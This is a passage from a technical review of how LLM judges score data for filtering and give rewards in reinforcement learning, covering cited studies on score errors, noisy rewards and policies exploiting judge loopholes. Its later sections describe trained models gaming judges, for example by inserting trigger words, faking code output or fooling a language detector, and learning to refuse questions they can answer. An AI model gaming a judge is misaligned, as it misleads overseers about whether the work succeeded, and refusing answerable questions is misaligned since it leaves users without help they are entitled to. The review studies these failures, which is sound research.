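| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

(The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu.) These shares are large for a filter that normally accepts less than a tenth of the text. The score for one customer's review of a cup of tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu's procedure rounds to 3, enough to pass. The score for a lesson on binary code, already 4.17, hardly changed.

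Some of the increase may come from the tidying that any language model rewrite brings, since the experiment had no neutral paraphrase for comparison. Some of it also follows from Llama's instructions, under which a page that earns only two points may be disorganized and incoherent, while one that earns four should have a "clear and consistent writing style". Whether this is an error depends on what the score is meant to measure. A better-written tea review deserves a higher score if the goal is to find clear prose, but it is still not teaching material.

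The researchers also rewrote 20,000 documents from each of 26 subject areas. The average score rose in every area, but the areas had differed widely before the rewriting, with science near the top. Penedo and colleagues had found similar differences with their filter, which increased the share of pages about education, history and politics and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment and travel. These differences are not necessarily judge errors, because science pages may really be more educational. They still matter for a model that needs to write contracts, because filtering can reduce the share of legal text in its training data.

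Part of the problem may start with the LLM, which scored 100 documents an average of 0.77 points higher than human annotators did. We can infer little from this gap about ordinary web pages, because the researchers picked the documents whose classifier scores changed most after rewriting, where style is most likely to mislead. The annotators' training may matter too. When Ali and colleagues ran a pilot with the same instructions, some untrained annotators misunderstood the task, so the team added a training session before the main study.

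### Filters that improve trained models

Despite these errors, models trained on filtered data do better on benchmarks. Penedo and colleagues trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. It scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb scored 33%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%.

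The newest results cover more languages and larger models. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) translated about five million web documents into English and scored the translations with two English classifiers. They then trained small networks to predict those scores from the original text. The filters still helped despite the added translation step and extra classifier.

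| Model size | Data without a quality classifier | Educational filter | DCLM-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 38.5% | 41.4% | 40.9% |
| 3 billion parameters | 44.0% | 45.0% | 45.3% |
| 8 billion parameters | 52.9% | 53.2% | 53.4% |

The figures are averages over nine benchmarks. The gain shrinks from as much as 2.9 points to about half a point as the models get larger, but size may not be the reason, because only the smallest models trained on filtered data from the start. The larger ones used it only in a final phase, after most of their training (9.5 trillion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model).

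The gains also depend on the benchmark. For the smallest model, the educational filter raised the ARC score by ten points but barely changed the score on the English version of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. For the two larger models, it lowered the HellaSwag score slightly. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on unfiltered FineWeb was better at predicting forum posts and general web text, while one trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code. Because the filter shifts the model toward text that resembles exams, exam scores overstate how much the filter improves the model overall.

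Strict filtering also leaves less data for training. Su, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC*, note that the best-known filters discard about 90% of the available text, which leaves too little for training runs of 15 trillion tokens. They combined several classifiers and had models rephrase some of the text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a high-quality subset of the resulting dataset scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU than one trained on DCLM, the dataset from *DataComp-LM*.

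### Better benchmarks without a closer match

These gains do not prove that the filters find text close to their standard of good text. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested this for classifiers that learn from a reference set. They trained 350-million-parameter language models on progressively smaller top-scoring fractions of a web dataset. Accuracy on the easier ARC questions generally rose as the filter got stricter. But with most reference sets, the models' ability to predict text from the reference set improved only up to a point and then got worse. With two sets, the strictest filters left the models worse at this than no filter.

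The explanation lies in what such a classifier computes. An ideal one ranks documents by

how common such a document is in the reference set / how common it is on the web

Suppose one kind of document makes up 4% of the reference set and 2% of the web, while another makes up 1% and 0.1%. The ratios of reference share to web share are 2 and 10, so the filter ranks the second kind higher, although the first is four times as common in the reference set. It therefore selects documents unlike ordinary web text and gives little weight to reference texts that resemble it. Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed this by dividing one reference set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter got stricter, models steadily improved on the top tenth and became much worse on the bottom tenth. The top tenth also resembled the benchmark questions most, which would explain why accuracy rose.

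They also report that filtered data beat the reference set itself, with an accuracy of 53.8% against 50.1%. This is less surprising given that they were, in effect, comparing a strict filter with a loose one. No hand-picked collection was large enough to use, so the reference set was the top 20% of web text according to an earlier filter.

Filters that learn from LLM scores do not compute this ratio, so the explanation does not directly apply to them. But a rise in benchmark scores still cannot confirm that a quality score measures quality. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filters are most useful for removing bad text at scale, and less useful for picking out a tiny set of excellent documents. The earlier examples support this conclusion, since a lenient filter already removes most bad documents and gives less advantage to a favored style.

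### Percentile thresholds and quotas

Two LLMs can rank documents in nearly the same order but give them different scores. Ali and colleagues trained three classifiers, one each on scores from Gemma, Mistral and Llama. The rank correlations between the classifiers were above 0.87, yet the one trained on Gemma's scores consistently gave the highest ratings and the one trained on Llama's the lowest. A threshold of 3 would therefore keep very different amounts of text depending on the classifier.

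A percentile threshold, such as the top 30% of each classifier's scores, is unaffected by a constant offset or by any stretching or squeezing of the scale that leaves the order unchanged. Ali and colleagues kept documents that all three of their classifiers placed in the top 30%. Across 13 languages, this left 15.8% fewer tokens than a rule-based filter and raised benchmark results by about 7%. Using the top 40% instead kept 4.8% more tokens than the rule-based filter, and results still rose by 4% to 5%.

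A percentile cutoff keeps the same share of documents regardless of how many are good. Suppose a filter keeps the top 10% of the text in each language. If only 2% of the text in a language is good, at least four fifths of what the filter keeps is not good. If 30% is good, the filter discards at least two thirds of the good text. An absolute threshold would adapt to these differences if the scores were accurate.

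A percentile cutoff over the whole dataset also doesn't remove a bonus for style or subject, because the bonus changes how documents rank. Quotas address this by applying the percentile within each group. In the style example, keeping the top 5% of documents in the favored style and the top 5% of the rest returns the style's share to 10%. Sabolčec and colleagues do this for languages, keeping the top 10% of each. Their classifier gave lower scores in languages it was not trained on, but within those languages it still rated encyclopedia-style text above ordinary web pages, so the ranking remained useful.

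Quotas remove real differences in quality between groups as well as those caused by the judge's errors. If science pages really are better than shopping pages, equal quotas discard good science pages and keep mediocre shopping pages. Comparing the judge's scores with people's scores in each group can show which differences are errors. Developers can also choose the mixture of subjects by training models on different mixtures, which measures usefulness directly but takes more compute.

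### Estimating rating errors from similar documents

In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) try to correct the individual scores without using human labels. Their method, DS2, selects examples for instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from sample requests and answers.

DS2 starts by estimating an error matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the probability that the LLM gives a score of j to an example that deserves i. For a yes/no judge, the matrix contains only the sensitivity s, the false-positive rate f, and one minus each of them. DS2 finds each example's two nearest neighbors, the examples with the most similar embeddings. It assumes that all three deserve the same score and that the judge's errors on them are independent. If t is the share of good examples, then

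- share of examples accepted = t × s + (1 − t) × f
- share of neighboring pairs with both accepted = t × s² + (1 − t) × f²
- share of neighboring triples with all three accepted = t × s³ + (1 − t) × f³

Counting gives the three shares on the left, leaving three equations with three unknowns. For the judge in the running example and 10% good documents, the shares would be 27%, 11.7% and 8.0%. Solving the equations recovers the right values if we assume that s is larger than f. Egami and Shin's method without gold labels uses the same idea, but with three labelers for one text instead of one judge for three similar texts.

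DS2 then uses the matrix to estimate how many ratings are wrong. This judge accepts 270 of 1,000 documents, and an estimated 180 of those are bad. DS2 ranks the 270 by how well their ratings match those of their neighbors and changes the 180 worst matches to the score the neighbors suggest. On the six-point scale that Pang and colleagues used, this tended to lower high ratings toward 3, the most common score, so a further step limits the changes. Finally, DS2 sorts examples by corrected score and puts the most unusual ones first among those with equal scores.

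Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 examples selected this way from a set of 300,000. The table shows average results on five benchmarks.

| Model that rated the examples | Without score correction | With score correction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.7 | 61.1 |

Training on all 300,000 examples gave an average of 57.7, and training on 10,000 random ones gave 57.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from selecting by rating and variety, and the correction added between 0.4 and 1.2 points. Scores on individual benchmarks sometimes fell by several points, so any one of these differences could be due to chance. The average also rose when Pang and colleagues used corrected scores in two other selection methods and when they trained a different model, which makes a small real benefit more likely.

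They could not test whether the corrected scores are closer to the truth, because they had no true scores. They report that neighbors had more similar scores after the correction, but the correction moves scores toward those of their neighbors, so this would happen even if the changes were wrong. They acknowledge that similar texts can deserve very different scores, since changing one word can make a right answer wrong.

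DS2 also uses a single error matrix for all examples, which assumes that errors do not depend on content. Suppose a fifth of the bad documents are in a style the judge always accepts, and it rejects all the other bad ones. Its false-positive rate is still 20%. If neighbors always share a style, the three counts become 27%, 26.1% and 25.3%. The equations then give a sensitivity of 0.97, a false-positive rate of 0.001 and a good share of 28%, when the true share is 10%. DS2 would therefore treat the judge as nearly perfect and correct almost nothing. Human coders who checked a sample of the accepted documents would find that two thirds were bad.

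## Training on judge scores: the effect of random and systematic error

A filter scores a fixed collection of documents, but a policy in training changes what it writes in response to the scores. Whether a judge's errors only slow the policy's progress or make it worse at the task depends largely on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

### How J sets the speed of learning

Take a judge with sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, whose errors depend only on whether an answer is right. If the true reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

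expected reward = f + (s − f) × true reward = f + J × true reward

GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group. If a share t of the policy's answers to a prompt are right, that average is f + J × t, which leaves

- for a right answer: (f + J) − (f + J × t) = J × (1 − t)
- for a wrong answer: f − (f + J × t) = −J × t

The constant f cancels, and both results are J times what a perfect judge would give. The average update therefore points in the right direction but is smaller. With the running example's J of 0.70, the same average progress takes about 1.4 times as many steps. Random error also adds noise to each update, so matching a perfect judge's precision takes roughly 1/J² times as many answers, which is about twice as many for a J of 0.70 and about eleven times as many for a J of 0.3.

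El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, proved that the update shrinks by exactly J in Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide, and judge errors change the standard deviation too. In large groups, the factor becomes

J × (standard deviation of true rewards / standard deviation of judge's rewards)

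This equals the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth among answers to the same prompt. The table gives the size of the average update for the judge in the running example, relative to that for a perfect judge.

| Share of answers that are right | Mean subtracted only | Divided by standard deviation, large groups | Divided by standard deviation, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
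| 10% | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

When right answers are rare, the true rewards hardly vary, but false acceptances make the judge's rewards vary much more. Dividing by this larger standard deviation shrinks the update. False rejections have the same effect when nearly all answers are right. For graded scores with purely random error, updates in large groups are multiplied by the square root of the judge's reliability, so a reliability of 0.36 would make them 0.60 times as large as updates from error-free scores.

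### Training with random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this result to predict the whole course of training. If J is positive, the share of wrong answers falls toward zero. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. As long as J is positive, noise in their model changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

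The researchers tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They used unit tests to check whether each program was correct, then flipped verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps, with eight answers per prompt. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems.

| J | False-positive rate | Right answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
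|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

With the error rates of the running example (second row), the model improved by 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 with perfect verdicts. The runs were too short to show whether the model would eventually catch up with noisy verdicts. Even in theory, catching up could take very long, because late in training the share of wrong answers is inversely proportional to the square of training time if the judge never rejects a right answer, but only to training time itself if it sometimes does. Cutting the remaining errors tenfold would take about three times as much training in the first case and ten times as much in the second.

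The two settings with a J of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. Dividing by the standard deviation can explain at least the direction of this difference. For a prompt the model solves 12.8% of the time, the formula predicts that the setting with only false rejections learns more than twice as fast as the other in large groups, and about 25% faster in groups of eight. For a prompt the model nearly always solves, the formula predicts the opposite.

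There is therefore no general rule about which kind of random error is worse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports results for 25 combinations of the two error rates, also on programming. Raising false rejections from 5% to 50% while false acceptances stayed at 5% changed the best reward from 0.892 to 0.896. Raising false acceptances to 50% while false rejections stayed at 5% lowered it to 0.878. With both rates at 50%, where J is zero, it was 0.781. Nearly every combination was run only once, with the same random seed, and the paper warns against concluding from these results that one kind of error is generally preferable.

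### Limits on tolerating random errors

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in the programs and models that supply rewards. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, but the harm varies widely with the model and the training set-up.

Which model is trained can matter more than J. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models with PPO, an older method that compares rewards with a learned prediction instead of a group average. When they flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which leaves a J of only 0.2, Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on the math test MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, although J was higher, at 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such differences to how well the model already suits the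 task. Meaningless rewards did not help Llama-3.1-8B on math, but random rewards improved both models on two kinds of logic task that suited them.

Qwen models are not consistently more robust to scoring errors than Llama models. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several small models with scoring that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 40% of right ones. On a math test, Qwen3-4B scored 24.9%, compared with 52.2% when trained without these errors, while Llama-3.2-3B scored 52.6%, compared with 52.8%. The Llama model scored lower, at 51.0%, with milder noise, so differences of a point or two mean little here.

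Some of the improvement Qwen models show when trained on inaccurate rewards may not come from the rewards. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so this problem could affect much of the evidence that training tolerates reward errors.

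Errors on individual answers also do more harm than errors that reverse a whole group. According to Gupta and Joshi, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* found that flipping all the verdicts in up to 15% of groups left the best reward within two points of the error-free run. Flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This is probably because when every answer in a group is wrong, reversing all the verdicts leaves them equal, so the policy learns nothing from that group. Flipping each verdict with a 10% chance makes some wrong answers score higher than others in 57% of all-wrong groups of eight.

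A KL penalty, which holds the policy near its starting model, can turn slower learning into a permanent loss. Rad and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues both show that training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty, and judge errors weaken the reward's pull. In El Mansouri and colleagues' version, the balance point is

log-odds of a right answer at the end = log-odds at the start + J / (β × standard deviation of judge's rewards)

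where β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 1 and the model starts at 50%, the judge in the running example leads to a final accuracy of about 85%, while a perfect judge leads to nearly 100%. With a β of 0.1 or less, both end up near 100%.

El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points under random errors. To explain these losses, Gupta and Joshi point to three features of the experiments: a fixed number of passes through the data, a KL penalty, and the absence of clipping (a limit on how much one update can change an answer's probability). The penalty's weight was 0.01, so by the formula it should have caused almost no loss. The limited training time and the lack of clipping are more plausible causes. In a short follow-up with Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary clipping raised accuracy under noise by about six to seven points, though very tight clipping lowered it. The follow-up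 had no error-free run for comparison, so clipping may have improved training in general.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

The J result assumes that a judge treats all wrong answers alike. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested judges that don't. They trained small models from the Qwen and OLMo families to add and subtract several decimal numbers. A program checked the answers, and the researchers gave it one kind of error at a time. Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time.

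| Error added to the checker | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | OLMo, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts every answer that contains a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
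| Accepts every answer that contains a certain word associated with code | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although OLMo was still well behind at the end when the checker rejected half of its right answers. Systematic rejections did little harm because the policy stopped using the formatting mark that triggered them, and its right answers were then rewarded. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected everything written in English, which at first meant nearly every right answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that fooled the language detector. Such workarounds are possible only if some right answers can still be accepted, so if a judge rejects every answer on some subject, the policy gets no reward to learn from there.

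If a checker systematically accepts some kind of wrong answer, the policy can earn the reward without being right. The checker that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The answers in a group then all had the same reward, so learning stalled well short of what the model could have achieved. Rewarding the polite opening word had a similar effect. Rewarding the word associated with code was much worse, because the models also began to write code and invent its output instead of doing the arithmetic, and training reinforced that habit.

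To find out what separates a plateau from a collapse, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases. Common phrases led to a plateau if they tended to appear in right answers and to a collapse if they tended to appear in wrong ones. Frequency made a large difference. Two phrases had about the same association with wrong answers, but one appeared in 12.8% of the model's initial answers and the other in 5.9%. Training ended at 2% accuracy with the more common phrase and 89% with the rarer one. The rarer phrase had little chance to spread before the model learned to answer without it.

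The effect also depends on how consistently the judge makes the error. When the checker accepted the code-related word only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the word, and training was nearly normal. A plausible explanation is that a pattern spreads only while its average reward is higher than that of the policy's other answers. A model that is right 20% of the time would gain reward by switching to a wrong answer that the judge accepts half the time, but it would lose reward by switching if it were right 80% of the time.

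The main results held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But the task is simple and the researchers wrote the error rules themselves, so the experiment cannot show how often real judges cause a collapse. Experiments with judges' natural errors address that question.

### Harmless noise and destructive noise

Papers that call noisy rewards harmless have mostly studied different errors from papers that call them destructive. Lv and colleagues and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* flipped rewards at random. Zhu and Kang, whose 2026 paper calls noisy data "destructive" in its title, replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers the model had produced. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the average score across five math tests by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

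A wrong reference of this kind reverses the reward on its question. The checker rejects right answers and accepts a mistake the model already tends to make, so J is negative there even if it is positive on average. With random flips, the questions that have correct rewards outnumber the reversed ones, and the reversed ones have nothing in common.

*Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), from the AI lab of the investment firm Bridgewater, disputes earlier reports that training on "100% incorrect" answers lowers performance by only about 5%. Some of those answers may have been correct. Gupta and Joshi report that when Zhu and Kang checked labels built from a model's supposedly wrong answers, 16.4% were right. Results from such a set would understate the harm of training on wrong answers.

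The reassuring results apply only to the random part of an LLM judge's error. That part may be small, because judges tend to repeat their mistakes when asked again. A policy can also learn to produce the styles that judges favor.

### Why a low false-positive rate can mislead

Suppose 1% of wrong answers have a certain pattern, and the judge in the running example accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Its false-positive rate is 0.99 × 20% + 0.01 × 90% = 20.7%, only 0.7 points higher than it would be without the pattern. A calibration sample with 100 wrong answers has a 37% chance of including none with the pattern.

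When the policy cannot solve a prompt, all its answers are wrong, so GRPO can only favor the wrong answers that the judge accepts more often. As a simple model of training, suppose each round multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e raised to its expected reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The pattern's expected reward is 0.70 higher, so its odds roughly double each round.

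| Rounds of training | Answers with the pattern | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 25% | 38% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 92% | 84% | 0.06 |

The judge has not changed, but its false-positive rate has quadrupled because the policy now writes mostly the kind of wrong answer that the judge accepts. A J measured before training applies to the starting model's answers and can be far too high for the answers the policy writes later.

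The pattern has less of an advantage on prompts that the policy often solves, because the judge also accepts 90% of right answers. In this simple model, the pattern would stay rare on those prompts. But a policy does not learn each prompt separately, so a pattern that earns reward on hard prompts can spread to easier ones.

Egashira and colleagues found that training can go worse with a checker that has a lower initial false-positive rate. They compared a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but training went worse with it, especially for OLMo. This is probably because it rewarded the policy for consistently guessing too high or too low.

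## Which judge errors a trained model learns

In the training experiments so far, researchers mostly chose the errors and built them into the checker. A developer who trains on an existing judge faces errors nobody chose, and a policy will exploit only some of them. Testing the judge by itself is a poor way to predict which ones. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained policies against two math judges, one a fine-tuned version of the other. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and the original in only one of three.

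### Exposure

A policy can learn to trigger an error only if it sometimes does so by chance. Lyu and colleagues therefore combine two rates into one number:

exposure = answers per training step × share of the policy's answers with the pattern × share of those that the judge wrongly accepts

Exposure is the number of wrongly rewarded answers to expect per step at the start of training. In one experiment, the judge wrongly accepted answers with one pattern 61% of the time and answers with another 90% of the time. The starting policy produced the first pattern in 2.13% of its answers and the second in 0.59%. With 256 answers per step, exposure was 3.3 for the first pattern and 1.4 for the second. The policy learned to exploit the first, although someone testing only the judge would have predicted the second.

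The researchers used GRPO to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters for 300 steps on math problems with whole-number answers. The judges compared each answer with a reference answer. The researchers tracked 14 kinds of empty answer, which contain no real math but which earlier studies had found such judges to accept. On its own, the policy almost never wrote them (19 of 174,760 answers), so before GRPO the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by empty ones. Each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three starting policies so that no kind was common in all three.

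The 36 main runs used seven judges, four for the main test and three to check whether the rule carried over to new judges. Three runs started from a policy without seeded patterns. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That first pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of these runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in two.

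Exposure had a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. In the main test, exposure ranked an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the false-positive rate alone. A judge's false-positive rates are therefore useful on their own for ruling out harmless patterns, and exposure helps most in choosing among the patterns that the judge does accept.

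Six more runs tested the rule with only two patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers picked pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, as in the example above, and exposure predicted the result correctly in all six runs. Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the number of steps before it began was about 280 divided by the exposure, or about 140 steps at an exposure of 2. In the two-pattern runs, it began somewhat sooner than this formula predicts.

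All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with an exposure of 9.4 did not spread. The way GRPO computes advantages explains much of this. If a share q of a large group's answers earn the reward, each rewarded answer has an advantage of

√((1 − q) / q)

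The judges that were open to exploitation accepted roughly 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, which gives advantages of 2.0 and 0.75. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time would also earn slightly less than the policy's average answer on the easy problems, so training would discourage it. (The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

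Exposure predicts only which pattern the model learns first. The more frequent pattern won at first in four of the two-pattern runs, but in three of those four, the pattern that the judge accepted more often later took over. Once one pattern fills most of a group, the group's average reward is close to that pattern's acceptance rate, so only responses with a higher acceptance rate can still become more common. The false-positive rate may therefore matter more the longer training continues.

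Fixing a single flaw did not help much either. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern, and exploitation still occurred in all four. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern would win in three of them. When the rule blocked the pattern that had won the original run, another pattern won only 10 or 20 steps later than the first one had.

The study's main weakness is the seeding. The three runs without it showed no exploitation, so the results show how patterns compete once a policy produces them, but are weak evidence of how often a policy would start producing them. An audit of exposure also needs a list of patterns to look for. Policies already have subtler habits, such as sounding confident, so these need no seeding, but the study did not include any.

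### Errors that spread to new questions

A policy that learns an error on its training questions may not repeat it on others. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 training runs with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing. The graders included an answer key, several LLM judges that saw no reference answer, and graders with errors added by hand.

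The table compares how strongly each kind of error affected new questions with how strongly it affected the training questions.

| The grader's error | Effect on new questions, relative to training questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts a fixed but arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepts particular wrong answers that other judges reject | 9% |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejects most right answers to certain kinds of question | 77% to 87% |

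When the judge wrongly rewards an answer to a question, the trained model memorizes that answer for that question. It can carry the error over to a new question only if something in the question or in its own answer, such as the subject or the length, indicates that the error applies.

Trained models do not learn a judge's correct verdicts about single answers either. Yue and Vance compared each trained model with the untrained model, which sampled 32 answers per question and abstained on the questions where its answers agreed least. On a 100-point scale, models trained with the answer key did 0.8 points worse than this baseline, and models trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge did 0.3 points better. Training had mainly taught the models to abstain when they were uncertain, without needing the 32 samples.

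A judge's uncertainty about a whole kind of question has much wider effects on the trained model. At its default setting, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer nearly every question, so the researchers also tested stricter thresholds. At the strictest threshold, about 98%, the judge accepted about 35% of answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave that answer only a 96% chance of being right.

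Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states on a separate test list. After training with this strict judge, it refused to answer 98% of those questions, although none of them had appeared in training. It refused only 1% of questions about the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so most of the knowledge remained after training.

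### The twelve verdicts

Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state, and the model had answered 12 of them correctly. To test whether those 12 answers determined what happened to the whole category, Yue and Vance copied a strict judge's rejections into a fixed grader. They then set the verdicts on the 12 answers by hand and left the rest unchanged.

| Right answers rejected, of 12 | Known capitals Llama refuses on new questions | Known capitals Qwen refuses on new questions |
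|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages two runs, which sometimes differed a lot. With none of the 12 answers rejected, one Llama run refused 9% of the capitals and the other 54%. The result was clearer with a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as grading with the answer key did. With this grader, rejecting all 12 answers instead of none raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90%, and all three runs with rejections had far higher rates than any of the three without.

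The reward for abstaining may explain why so few verdicts have such a large effect. "I don't know" always earns half a point, so it is the better choice on any kind of question where the judge accepts fewer than half of the model's answers. The model had answered five of the 17 training questions incorrectly. If the judge rejected those five answers and four correct ones, it would reject nine of 17, just over half.

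This would also explain why the models often went further than their judges. One strict judge rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day countries, but the Llama models trained with it refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day countries. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, systematic rejections did little harm because the model could change its answer to avoid them. Here the model cannot change the question, and abstaining is the only safe way to get any reward.

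Overall accuracy and the overall abstention rate barely reflect the loss. In the lenient version of the experiment, Llama abstained on 8% of the regular test questions when the grader accepted the 12 answers and on 6% when it rejected them. Its average reward, scored with the answer key, fell only from 74.1 to 71.4. Only 11 of the 750 regular test questions were about former states whose capitals Llama had known, too few to change an average much.

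Strict judges changed which questions the models refused more than how many they refused. Models trained with strict judges withheld answers they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. To find a category that a model has stopped answering, a developer has to break refusals down by kind of question.

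A jury of judges does not solve the problem, because judges tend to reject the same right answers, just as they share other errors. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, set to the same strictness, rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 answers. Models trained with this vote refused questions about 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the capitals they had known.

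The jury separated right from wrong answers better than its members did, so it could use a looser threshold without accepting more wrong answers. Yue and Vance did not train with such a jury, but by their count it would still have rejected four of Llama's 12 right answers. In the experiment above, four rejections were enough to lose most of the category.

The researchers built their list of capitals after noticing that judges doubted former states, so the list is a deliberately severe test. But they found a second case in new questions asking which country a place is in. Llama models trained with strict judges refused to give 83% of the answers that Llama had been sure of and right about, compared with 42% after equally strict random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key. It is not yet known whether doubts spread in the same way in longer, open-ended answers.

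### Judge strength and the gap between judge and policy

Researchers disagree about what determines how quickly and how badly a policy exploits a judge. Some think it depends on the quality of the judge. Others think it depends on the judge's ability relative to the policy's, so exploitation should get worse as the policy catches up with the judge and overtakes it. If the second view is right, a judge that works well today may fail when it is used to train a stronger policy, even though the judge has not changed.

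Weakening the judge does not distinguish the two accounts, because it also narrows the gap between judge and policy. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Haosen Wang (2026) therefore varied both. Wang trained two small policies on grade-school math in 12 combinations of policy and judge, using judges that saw each solution but no reference answer. Wang measured judge quality by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, and defined the gap as the log-odds of the AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy.

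The judges accepted more and more wrong answers as training went on. Wang expressed this increase as a share of the distance between the judge's original false-positive rate and 100%. Before running most of the experiments, he chose two comparisons in which the combination with the larger gap had the weaker judge.

| Policy and judge (parameters) | Gap in the judge's favor | Judge's AUC | Steps to cover half the distance | Share covered in steps 101–150 |
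|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, 3 billion | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 82% |
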